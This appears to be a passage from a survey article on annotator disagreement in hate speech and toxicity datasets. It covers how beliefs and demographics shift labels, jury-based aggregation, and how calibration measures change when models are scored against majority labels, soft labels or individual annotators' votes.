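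Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap above 0.5 in the words they highlighted, and some highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for these pairs and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77). If the dissenters had misread the posts, we would expect them to highlight different words. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the annotators more likely saw the same evidence but disagreed about where offence becomes hate.

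That seems the best explanation for many of these posts, but the test is less decisive than it sounds. HateXplain's posts came from keyword searches, and where a post contains a slur, nearly anyone will highlight it, even someone who is skimming or who then clicks the wrong label. High overlap rules out annotators failing to notice the relevant words, but not other kinds of carelessness. Muhumuza and colleagues also say that, with three annotators per post, a two-to-one vote could come from one person's misreading.

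The method is also less useful for implicit hate, which may have no particular words to highlight, so low overlap wouldn't mean an annotator had been careless.

### Confidence ratings and eye movements

A simpler approach is to ask annotators how sure they are. *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* (Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset in which 43 people read 90 German sentences about women while a camera tracked their eyes. They rated the hatefulness of each sentence from 1 to 7 and their certainty from 1 to 5.

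For each rating, the researchers calculated how far it was from the average of everyone else's. They then adjusted for each person's habits, so that "confident" means more confident than that person usually was, and sorted the ratings into four groups:

| | Less confident | More confident |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the others' average | 570 | 881 |
| Close to the others' average | 775 | 1,137 |

About 61% of the ratings far from the average were confident, compared with 59% of those close to it, so people who disagreed with the group were about as sure as people who agreed with it. This is much easier to explain if dissenters had different thresholds than if they were mostly guessing. But 570 dissenters were unsure, and a soft label would count them in the same way as the 881 confident ones.

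Eye movements helped identify uncertainty but not disagreement with other people. Less confident readers fixated on the words more often and went back over the sentence more. Readers also fixated more often on sentences they found hateful. No eye measurement predicted how far a rating would be from other people's. Alaçam and colleagues think this is reasonable, since readers are unlikely to know how others will answer.

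Confidence ratings are easy to add to most annotation tasks, whereas eye tracking usually isn't practical for crowdworkers. But a person can be confidently mistaken about a coded phrase, and someone who clicks through a task without reading may claim to be certain. This evidence also comes from one small collection of sentences on one subject. Alaçam and colleagues say that many researchers collect confidence ratings but leave them out of the published data or reduce them to a yes or no.

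### Predicting disagreement from the text

At least some of the disagreement depends on the posts themselves and is not purely random, because models can partly predict it from the text. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict, from a post's text alone, how much annotators' graded ratings of it would vary. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was about 0.3 to 0.45 across three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language.

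Small samples lower these correlations. With four or five ratings per post, the recorded variance is a poor estimate of how much people disagree, so even a perfect model couldn't match it closely. The correlation was highest (0.45) for the hate speech data, which had about 11 annotators per post after filtering, and lowest (0.31) for the toxicity data, where most posts had five. This is consistent with small panels being part of the problem, although the datasets also differ in subject matter and rating scales.

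The models underestimated how polarised the most polarised posts were. On Zhang and Çöltekin's opposition index, where 1 means an even split between the two ends of the scale, they typically predicted around 0.4 for posts recorded close to 1. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such posts were too rare to learn from, that a few stray ratings can make a post look polarised when the panel is small, and that some of the opposition comes from the annotators' own views rather than the text.

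Predictable disagreement undermines the Dawid–Skene model's assumption that annotators' errors have nothing to do with what they are reading. It doesn't prove that the disagreement is reasonable, because mistakes can be predictable too. Long, garbled or slangy posts probably cause more misreadings, and a model could learn to recognise such posts.

Researchers can also mistake genuine disagreement for annotation error when they clean their data. One popular method flags posts whose labels a model gives a low probability throughout training, on the theory that those labels are probably wrong. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, applied it to MD-Agreement, Social Bias Frames and Measuring Hate Speech. In all three, the model gave lower probabilities to labels that more annotators had disputed, with correlations between probability and agreement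 of 0.37 to 0.45. A team that deleted the flagged posts as mislabelled would also delete many contested ones, which would make its annotators appear to agree more than they did.

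## Whose judgements the labels represent

Even careful, sincere and stable votes may represent only the annotators who cast them. If 60% of a dataset's annotators call a post offensive, its soft label is 0.6, but a different pool might have produced 0.4 or 0.8. A model that matches the soft label therefore matches the judgements of a particular group, often whichever crowdworkers took the job. Most crowdworkers are fairly young, for example, and *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that a majority vote among them hides the distinct views that older adults can have about ageing.

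### How beliefs and identity shift the labels

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports the survey of 641 annotators and 15 posts mentioned earlier. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swear words. No post had more than one of these features. The annotators, all in the United States, rated how offensive and how racist each post was, then answered questions about their beliefs and identity.

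The table shows correlations between annotators' characteristics and their average ratings. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Annotator characteristic | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | African American English, rated as racist | Swearing, rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | Not significant |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.53 | Not significant | Not significant |
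| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | Not significant | 0.25 |

"Racist beliefs" here means a high score on a standard questionnaire about denying racial inequality and resenting minorities. Squaring the correlations shows that these beliefs are associated with about a third of the variation between annotators on the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% on the posts in African American English. Sap and colleagues present both associations as main findings, but the first is far stronger.

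Annotators' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white annotators gave them 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, or in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. The researchers had expected white annotators to rate the posts in dialect as more toxic.

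Fifteen hand-picked posts are a narrow basis for general conclusions, so Sap and colleagues ran a second study with 571 posts and 173 annotators. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, and conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. But some of these posts also contained swearing or slurs, which could partly explain the conservatives' ratings.

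Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with Perspective's scores, in what they call a pilot study. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

Annotators' labels also vary with their opinions of the group a post mentions. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) asked 857 American adults to rate the warmth and competence of a typical member of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals. The participants then labelled 56 posts about these groups, all of which earlier annotators had disagreed on. For each extra point of competence they gave a group on an eight-point scale, participants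 applied the hate label about 3% more often to posts about that group, and their odds of disagreeing with other participants fell by about 25%. Perceived warmth had no significant effect.

The effect on the hate label is small, and it reversed in a larger dataset of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled by 18 trained annotators. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues estimated each group's stereotype from the words that tend to appear near its name in Wikipedia. Posts about groups stereotyped as competent were less likely to have a hateful majority label. The researchers suggest that the annotators, mostly young, educated liberals, had learned to look out for attacks on marginalised groups. Gab's users may also have written more hate about those groups. Annotators again disagreed less about posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as competent.

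A soft label near 0.5 may therefore partly reflect what annotators think of the people mentioned in a post. Classifiers trained on the Gab labels also flagged harmless posts more often when the posts mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. One type of classifier flagged every harmless test post that mentioned bisexual people, but only 3% of those that mentioned Buddhists.

All these annotators were American, so the effect sizes may not apply elsewhere. The research in eight countries cited by Röttger and colleagues suggests they would vary.

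### Group averages and individual annotators

A difference between two groups' averages is weak evidence about any one member. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen Black annotator would rate the anti-Black posts as more offensive than a randomly chosen white annotator would about 58% of the time. Someone who used race alone to guess which of the two gave the higher rating would be wrong about 42% of the time. Treating a group's average as a fact about its members is called the ecological fallacy.

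Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics help predict individual annotators' labels. They used 111,780 labels by 5,002 people from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity dataset. They started with a model that learns each annotator's habits separately, then added a component shared by everyone in the same demographic group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34. As a control, they shuffled the annotators into random groups of the same sizes.

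Orlikowski and colleagues found that the model did no better with annotators' real demographic groups than with random groups, with no significant difference for any category of gender, age, education or sexual orientation. On women's labels, for example, it scored 62.23 out of 100 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

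*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) used the same dataset and found that demographics do help predict annotators' ratings, which were on a scale from 0 to 4. An ordinary model that made one prediction per comment was off by 0.90 points on average. A model that also used each annotator's demographic groups was off by 0.81, and one that used both the groups and the annotator's identity was off by 0.61.

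These results are compatible because demographics are useful when nothing else is known about a person, but add little once a model has seen about 20 of that person's votes. Orlikowski and colleagues caution that their result might not hold for combinations of attributes, such as gender and education, or for datasets where the posts attack the same groups the annotators belong to. Kumar and colleagues' dataset covers toxicity in general, so being a woman or a gay man may make no difference to how someone rates most of its comments.

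### What a large panel reveals

With three to five votes per post, researchers usually can't compare groups of raters on a single post. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, instead collected many votes on each of a small number of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The raters judged the chatbot's last reply. "Unsafe" covers dangerous advice, misinformation and political endorsements as well as hate.

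DICES has two parts. In the first, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations, and Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast. The second has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from raters in India and the United States. It would allow a comparison between countries, but the paper concentrates on the first part. Both parts record the raters' demographics. Because every rater in the first part saw every conversation, differences between groups there can't come from the groups having seen different material.

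Three raters would often miss a division that is clear in a panel of this size, and would often leave out whole groups. Of the 104 remaining American raters, 23 are Black, and a random draw of three would include no Black raters 47% of the time.

Even this panel is small for comparing groups on one conversation. If about half of the 23 Black and 25 white raters called a reply unsafe, the two groups' shares could easily differ by 25 percentage points by chance. Patterns across many conversations are more reliable. Aroyo and colleagues found that white raters agreed with one another more than other groups did on two measures, while Latino raters agreed most on a third measure that corrects for chance.

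The majority of the panel's raters also disagreed with the company's safety expert on 34% of the 350 conversations. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". This happened even though the researchers counted a rater as saying "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16 questions, which should have made the panel look stricter. A model trained to match the panel would look too lenient to the experts, however well calibrated it was.

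Aroyo and colleagues recruited similar numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white raters so that they could compare the groups. The overall vote shares therefore reflect a balanced panel, not the American public. Anyone estimating public opinion from DICES would have to reweight the groups by their share of the population.

### Scoring a model against individual people

*DICES* records disagreement without changing how models are scored. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a new scoring method, which first removes the votes that people would not stand by, then estimates how many individuals would agree with each of a model's decisions.

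They assume that each annotator has a "primary label" for a post, the one they would choose most often if they could label it many times without remembering their earlier answers. Let f be the probability that a vote differs from the annotator's primary label. Two votes by the same person on the same post will differ if exactly one of them is a slip, so with two possible labels the rate of self-disagreement is

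r = 2f(1 − f)

and therefore

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Jigsaw's Civil Comments data contains about 100,000 repeat votes. Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an f of about 0.18. The researchers then correct the vote. If p is the recorded share of "toxic" votes, the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is

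p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

For a comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten, p* is about 0.65. Slips move the vote totals closer to an even split, so removing them makes the majority larger. If f is larger than the minority's share of the votes, the method counts every minority vote as a slip and treats the comment as unanimous.

The last step is to score a model against a sample of these corrected individual labels. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* reports ROC AUC, among other measures, for the Jigsaw data. For a model that gives graded scores, this is the probability that a random toxic example scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A popular model for the Jigsaw task scored 0.973 against the majority labels and 0.726 against the individual labels. The paper's better-known comparison, a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, is between the best published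 score on majority labels and the score on individual labels of a hypothetical model that always predicts the majority label correctly.

A hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's yes-or-no answer would detect only 49% of individual "toxic" judgements, because the rest come from annotators who were outvoted. The same kind of model would be right 99.7% of the time at choosing the meaning of a word in a sentence, a task on which people mostly agree.

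The size of the fall is less certain. When the researchers estimated f from patterns across annotators instead of repeat votes, the imaginary model scored 0.81 rather than 0.73. If annotators remembered their earlier answers, the repeat votes would make them look more consistent than they are, and the method would count some slips as real opinions. On comments that the same people had labelled at least three times, the correction closed only 27% of the gap between the measured accuracy and the figure based on each person's most frequent answer.

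The 0.73 limit also applies only to models that answer yes or no. A model that scored a comment with a 9–1 vote higher than one with a 6–4 vote would rank the individual judgements better and get a higher ROC AUC. The fall in ROC AUC measures what is lost by reducing divided opinion to a single decision.

### When the target of a post is outvoted

Giving every annotator's vote equal weight still leaves a minority outnumbered, even when the post is about them. Suppose 100 people label a post that attacks an ethnic group, and 10 of them belong to that group. Eight of the 10 call it hateful, as do 27 of the other 90. The post gets 35 "hateful" votes, so the majority label is "not hateful" and the soft label is 0.35.

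Researchers could instead give the targeted group a larger share of the total weight, w. The soft label then becomes

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w)

| Weight of the targeted group | Soft label for "hateful" | Majority label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (one person, one vote) | 0.35 | Not hateful | 0.93 bits |
| 25% | 0.43 | Not hateful | 0.98 bits |
| 40% | 0.50 | Tie | 1 bit |
| 50% | 0.55 | Hateful | 0.99 bits |
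| 100% | 0.80 | Hateful | 0.72 bits |

A model that gives "hateful" a probability of 0.35 matches the first row exactly, but it is 20 percentage points too low for the fourth row and 45 too low for the last, even though the post and the model are the same in every row. Annotators also disagree less about the post in the last row than in the first, because the targeted group is fairly united.

Weighting can also lower a soft label. If members of a group recognise a reclaimed slur as friendly and outsiders don't, giving the members' votes more weight makes the post look less hateful. If identity doesn't affect the votes, weighting changes nothing. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, reweighting by race would have made no reliable difference to the ratings of African American English.

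Most datasets have too few votes per post to give extra weight to those from the targeted group. With five annotators drawn at random, a group that makes up 10% of the pool has no member on the panel 59% of the time. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) therefore predicts the missing judgements. One model identifies the group a post might harm. A second predicts how a person would rate the post, given a short description of their demographics and their answers to a survey about their experiences online. Together, the models estimate how members of the targeted group would rate the post.

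Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of the targeted group should have a special say because they bear the harm and are likely to have the most relevant experience. Compared with a model given no information about the annotators, their model reduced the error by 22% for individual ratings, 22% for the average rating of the targeted group's members and 33% for the variance among annotators. The variance result is the most relevant to uncertainty. The researchers suggest that a high predicted variance could be a reason to send a post to a human moderator.

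Demographics alone and the survey alone each cut the error on individual ratings by about 10%, so developers could get much of the benefit by asking whether people had seen or been targeted by toxic content, without asking about their sexuality or religion. But part of the improvement from combining the two may come from recognising individuals. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of answers belonged to more than one annotator, so a full description nearly identifies a person. This also weakens the privacy argument for using descriptions instead of names or numbers.

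Predicting a group's judgements is also no substitute for asking its members. If few of them took part in the original annotation, the model has little data to learn from, and its errors would be hardest to notice for the smallest groups.

### Choosing a jury

Fleisig and colleagues use a model to determine whose judgement is most relevant to a post, whereas *Jury Learning* leaves that choice to the developer or moderator. The developer or moderator fills 12 jury seats by specifying characteristics, for instance six women and six men, or four Black jurors whenever a post is about race. The software draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the post and averages their ratings. It repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median result. It also reports how often the juries reached different verdicts, so a moderator can see whether the decision depended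 on which members of a group were drawn.

Jury learning, which models annotators individually, helped most where the ordinary classifier was weakest. On the scale from 0 to 4, the ordinary classifier was off by an average of 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. The ordinary classifier's single prediction therefore fit some groups worse than others, which an error averaged over all annotators would not show.

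The researchers also asked moderators of Discord and Reddit communities to design juries. The proportion of non-white members in the 16 juries they analysed was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, and most of the moderators said they had wanted diversity or equal representation. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. Annotators had disagreed more about the comments in those decisions, with 46% of pairs giving different labels, compared with 37% for the other comments.

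Some of these reversals may have nothing to do with who was on the jury. The study compared jury learning with a different kind of classifier, and two classifiers often disagree about borderline comments. A fairer test would compare the moderators' juries with juries with the same make-up as the original dataset. A reversal also isn't necessarily an improvement, since community members weren't asked which decisions they preferred.

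### Comparing a model's uncertainty across groups

A model may also be more uncertain about some groups' judgements than others'. One way to examine this is conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible labels. Developers measure how poorly the model's probabilities fit the labels of posts it did not train on, then find the cut-off that, say, 90% of these posts stay within. For a new post, the set includes every label that would stay within the cut-off. A clear post might get the set {hateful}, while a doubtful one gets {hateful, not hateful}. If the new posts resemble the earlier ones, the method guarantees that at least 90% of the sets will contain the correct label on average.

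The guarantee holds for the pool as a whole, not for each group within it. Suppose a majority group makes up 90% of the pool and a minority group makes up 10%. If the sets contain the majority's labels 92% of the time and the minority's only 72% of the time, overall coverage is still 90%. Comparing coverage and the share of two-label sets across the groups would show whether a model was overconfident about the minority's judgements.

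Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, borrow from this framework to compare 11 models across annotators who are white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. They use the posts from Social Bias Frames and a newer dataset, CREHate, which has 1,580 posts with about 27 labels each. They report the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a model's probabilities and a label, rather than label sets or coverage. For each vote, they subtract the score against the majority label from the score against the annotator's own label. If a model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.7, the majority label is "hateful" and one annotator votes "not hateful", the result for that vote is 0.49 − 0.09, or 0.40.

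They then sort these differences into negative, zero and positive, and measure how much each group's mix of the three differs from the mix for all annotators. They conclude that most models are least uncertain about men's labels and most uncertain about non-white people's labels, and that this bias doesn't appear in ordinary accuracy scores.

The evidence for this is weak. Sorting the differences by sign discards the model's confidence, because a dissenting vote falls in the same class whether the model gives the majority label a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. The main measure therefore depends mainly on which label the model rates as more likely and how often a group dissents. The gaps are also tiny. For HateBERT, a widely used classifier, the divergence on Social Bias Frames was 0.00005 for white men and 0.0045 for non-white women, on a scale where 0 means an identical mix. A group that supplies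 most of the labels will almost automatically be close to the overall mix. On CREHate, non-white men were usually the closest group, which doesn't fit a general bias against non-white annotators. Urbinati and colleagues ask a useful question, but separate coverage rates for each group would answer it more directly.

### Can a platform use more than one standard?

A platform has to leave a comment up or take it down, and the distribution of annotators' votes doesn't settle which. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* makes this point against researchers who are satisfied when a model reproduces that distribution. One could also object that a platform should apply the same rule to everyone. If the outcome depends on how many seats a moderator gives to women or conservatives, users can't know in advance what is allowed, and every group has a reason to demand more seats.

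*Jury Learning* replies that an ordinary classifier also has an implicit jury, which nobody chose. In the dataset the researchers used, that jury was 74% white. A jury delivers a single verdict and can apply the same procedure to every post, so choosing its members openly still allows a common standard.

This reply works well where the labels are opinions. A platform that trains its software on crowdworkers' reactions already enforces the views of a particular group, even if it presents the result as a neutral rule. The reply works less well where annotators apply detailed written guidelines, because a post can break a written rule whether or not the targeted group is offended. Members of the group could still help write the guidelines and explain coded phrases that other annotators would miss, but there is less reason to give their votes extra weight.

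*Jury Learning* also warns that a platform could deliberately choose a biased jury, or blame the jury for decisions that the platform itself should defend. It recommends that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try different ones, so that people affected by a decision can see whose judgement it followed and argue for a different jury.

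## What a model's confidence should be compared with

In *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), three of five annotators called the tweet "This is why so many people think Germans are the worst tourist" offensive. Suppose a classifier gives "offensive" a probability of 0.6 for this tweet. Even if everyone accepts these five people as the right judges, the 0.6 could be accurate or badly wrong, depending on what it is a probability of.

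### Two meanings of one probability

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers interpret a model's confidence in two ways. Some take a confidence of 0.6 that a tweet is offensive as the chance that this prediction matches the majority label. They check this by counting how often predictions with a confidence of about 0.6 are correct across many posts. Others take it as the share of people who would call the tweet offensive, which they can check on that tweet alone if enough people label it.

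Descriptions of calibration are often ambiguous between the two readings. Baan and colleagues quote a paper's statement that an event with a predicted probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time. The "event" could be the model's label being correct or a person choosing that label.

A classifier's chance of being correct can be higher or lower than the share of people who hold the majority's view. If the classifier reliably picks the majority's side on tweets like the one about Germans, its chance of being correct is close to 1, although only 60% of people hold that view. If a post is written in a dialect that is rare in the classifier's training data, and every reader of that dialect finds the post offensive, the share is 1, but the classifier may do little better than guessing.

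Most classifiers learn from one label per text, and training adjusts them to make those labels as probable as possible. Baan and colleagues argue that this gives a classifier no way to represent uncertainty about its own correctness. At best, its probabilities describe how labels vary. But a classifier can learn only the variation in its training labels, and majority voting removes most of that variation.

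### Uncertainty in the data and uncertainty from limited knowledge

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it lies in the data, so more training examples would not remove it. They call it epistemic when it comes from limited knowledge, so more examples or a better model would reduce it.

A single probability does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but comparing several models can. Suppose developers train five copies of a classifier from different starting points. For one tweet, all five give "offensive" a probability of 0.6. For another, three give it a probability of 1 and two give it 0. The average is 0.6 for both tweets, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. For the first tweet, each copy's entropy is also 0.97 bits, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. For the second, each copy's entropy is 0, so all of the uncertainty comes from differences between the copies, which is a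 sign that it is epistemic.

Researchers do not agree on which kind of uncertainty annotator disagreement reflects. Baan and colleagues class variation in people's labels as aleatoric and the risk of model error as epistemic. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, call annotator disagreement epistemic, although they also hold that the distribution of annotations is the ground truth for ambiguous data. "Aleatoric" seems the better term for a model that sees only the text, since more training data would not make people agree about the tweet about German tourists.

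Even so, the disagreement is irreducible only for a given text, set of instructions and group of annotators, since more context or clearer guidelines can resolve some of it. Votes are also a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. If a classifier gives 0.6 to the unanimous post in an unfamiliar dialect, its uncertainty is reasonable, but comparing the score with the votes would count it as an error of 0.4.

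### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a classifier labels 100 posts. On 60 of them its average confidence is 0.95 and it gets 54 right, an accuracy of 0.90. On the other 40 its average confidence is 0.70 and it gets 22 right, an accuracy of 0.55. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

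The Brier score needs no bins. For each post, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the standard of comparison, then averages over posts:

BS = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − qᵢₖ)²

The model's probability for label k on post i is pᵢₖ. The standard, qᵢₖ, can be the majority label, written as 1 for that label and 0 for the rest, or it can be the soft label. (The Brier scores given earlier for individual annotators count one label only, which halves the figure when there are two.)

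The choice of standard can reverse the result. The table shows three models on posts where annotators split 3–2. Each model always favours the majority's label.

| Confidence in the majority label | ECE against the majority label | ECE against a random annotator's label | Brier score against the majority label | Brier score against the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
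| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 |

The model with a confidence of 0.6, described earlier, matches the human split exactly but looks badly underconfident. The model with a confidence of 1.0 has no calibration error, but a moderator who used its output to gauge opinion would think that nobody defends these posts, when two in five people do.

### The argument against calibrating to the majority

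Baan and colleagues turned this kind of example into a general argument in 2022. It runs as follows:

1. On some texts people inherently disagree, so each text has a distribution of labels instead of one true label.
2. A classifier that predicts this distribution exactly, for every text, should count as perfectly calibrated.
3. The usual calibration error treats a prediction as correct when it equals the majority label.
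4. The ideal classifier always predicts the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%.
5. Its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree.
6. Its calibration error is therefore above zero, and can fall to zero only if its probabilities move away from the human ones.

Steps 3 to 6 are definitions and arithmetic, so a critic has to reject step 1 or step 2. Step 1 is an empirical claim, to which Baan and colleagues add the assumption that annotators draw their labels independently from the same distribution. This is a simplification for toxicity, where groups of annotators can differ systematically. Step 2 is a stipulation about what calibration is for, and someone who wants to know how often a filter agrees with the majority has no reason to accept it.

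One test of the argument used ChaosNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 votes per item. An "oracle" that reported the vote shares had a calibration error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier, had an error of 0.14 and so looked better calibrated than the human votes. The oracle's error would be smaller in most datasets, because ChaosNLI was built from items on which no more than three of the five original annotators had agreed. If half of a dataset's posts were unanimous and the other half split 3–2, the oracle's error would be 0.2.

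The penalty also grows with the number of annotators, even though the model stays the same and the majority labels become more reliable. For example, if posts divide the population 60/40, a model that gives the more popular label a probability of 0.6 is accurate. When one randomly chosen person labels each post, the model is right 60% of the time and its calibration error is 0. When the label is the majority vote of five people, the model is right 68% of the time and the error is 0.08. The error rises to about 0.25 with 25 people and approaches 0.4 with very large panels.

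Replacing the majority label with individual votes removes this problem, but a model can still appear perfectly calibrated without distinguishing contested posts from clear ones. Suppose again that half of the posts are unanimous and half split 3–2, and a model gives the majority label 0.8 on all of them. Across the dataset, 80% of votes are for the majority label, so the calibration error against individual votes is 0, even though the model's probability differs from the vote share by 0.2 on every post. Baan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing probabilities with votes one item at a time. They suggest measuring the difference between the model's entropy and the annotators', checking whether both rank the labels in the same order, and calculating the total variation distance. With two labels, that distance is the gap between the model's probability and the vote share.

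They also estimated how well a classifier could realistically do. They drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item, treated each label's share of those votes as a model's predicted probability, and compared the results with all 100 votes. Two such human "classifiers" made errors of almost the same size and spread, while RoBERTa made large errors far more often. Few toxicity datasets have enough votes per item for this kind of benchmark.

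### When the majority label is the right standard

A moderation filter has to remove a post or leave it up. Its operators could object that they need to know how often its decisions are right, and that disagreement among annotators is a matter for sociologists.

This reply holds where a decision can be right or wrong regardless of opinion, as when annotators apply detailed written rules. Baan and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper that prescriptive datasets have, by definition, no uncertainty in the data, so developers can safely train models so that their confidence matches their accuracy.

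The reply also holds when a majority vote decides the outcome. Suppose users can appeal a removal to a panel of five people, who vote. The platform would want to know how likely the panel is to uphold the removal. For a post that 60% of people find offensive, that probability is 68%. The soft label is 60%, while a model that treats the majority label as the truth learns to be nearly certain.

This reply fails when the harm from a decision depends on how many people object. Suppose a platform counts three units of harm for each reader who loses a post they consider acceptable, and one unit for each reader who sees a post they find offensive. It does the least harm by removing only posts that more than 75% of readers find offensive. The tweet about German tourists, at 60%, should stay up. A model calibrated to the majority might report a confidence near 1, and the platform would take the tweet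 down. The reply also fails when a platform relies on low confidence to send contested posts to human moderators.

Baan and colleagues propose that a model's probabilities should describe people's labels, and that developers should estimate the risk of error separately. Developers could train another model to predict when the classifier will be wrong, or compare the answers of several classifiers, as with the five copies above.

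### Temperature scaling on contested posts

Developers often try to fix overconfidence after training, most commonly with temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before the conversion. A T above 1 moves the probabilities towards an even split, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1. For example, if a classifier has two labels and their scores differ by 2, the likelier label has a probability of 0.88. A T of 2 lowers this to 0.73, and a T of 0.5 raises it to 0.98. The predicted label stays the same because the scores keep their order. Developers choose the T that makes the labels most probable on a set of examples the model did not train on.

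Those labels are usually majority labels, and *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating to them leaves a model more confident than people's votes justify. For example, a model might give 0.88 to the majority label on posts where only 60% of people chose it. Every one of these predictions is correct according to the majority labels, so the fit keeps improving as confidence rises towards 1, which pushes T down. With soft labels, the fit is best at a confidence of 0.6, which requires a T of about 4.9, so the same posts push T up. The final T is fitted to the whole dataset, but it is lower with majority labels than with soft labels.

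The proof assumes that on contested posts the model gives the majority label a higher probability than the share of annotators who chose it, so it covers only those where the model predicts the majority label. When a model confidently predicts the other label, the mistake raises T, and raises it more with majority labels than with soft ones. A classifier that makes many mistakes on contested posts would therefore show less of the bias.

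Tao and colleagues also prove that the mismatch with people's votes does not shrink, and generally grows, as the entropy of the vote rises. They assume that the majority's share falls as entropy rises, which is always true with two labels, and that the model is about equally confident on contested and clear items. Tests of model uncertainty are meant to check whether the second assumption holds, so the theorem describes what happens if a model fails such a test. In their experiments with images and textual inference, the mismatch did grow with entropy.

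Tao and colleagues simulated three groups of points, with annotators split 70/30 on one of them. Temperature scaling with majority labels reduced the calibration error against the majority, which is the usual measure, from 3.25% to 1.11%. But it raised the error against the labels of randomly chosen annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%.

The simplest correction is to choose the temperature T with soft labels. Tao and colleagues tried this on ChaosNLI with a large version of RoBERTa. Measured against individual annotators' labels, the model's calibration error was 27.8% before any adjustment, 10.6% after temperature scaling with majority labels and 3.2% with soft labels. One randomly chosen vote per item did just as well, with an error of 2.8%. One vote was enough because T is a single number and the random votes average out over more than a thousand items. This helps toxicity research, where large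 panels are rare.

A cruder method has been proposed for datasets that have kept only the majority labels. If the model gives the majority label an average probability of 0.8, the method treats the remaining 0.2 as an estimate of human disagreement and divides it equally among all the labels. With two labels, the target for every item becomes 0.9 for the majority label and 0.1 for the other. This reduced the error on ChaosNLI to 4.2%. But the method is circular, because it infers people's disagreement from the model's confidence, and it barely helped one skin disease classifier.

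More flexible adjustments did not help when they used majority labels. One that recombines the scores of all the classes did slightly worse than temperature scaling, with an error of 11.6% on ChaosNLI. Using soft labels with the same adjustment reduced the error to 2.6%. Since only the labels differed, this is good evidence that they cause the problem.

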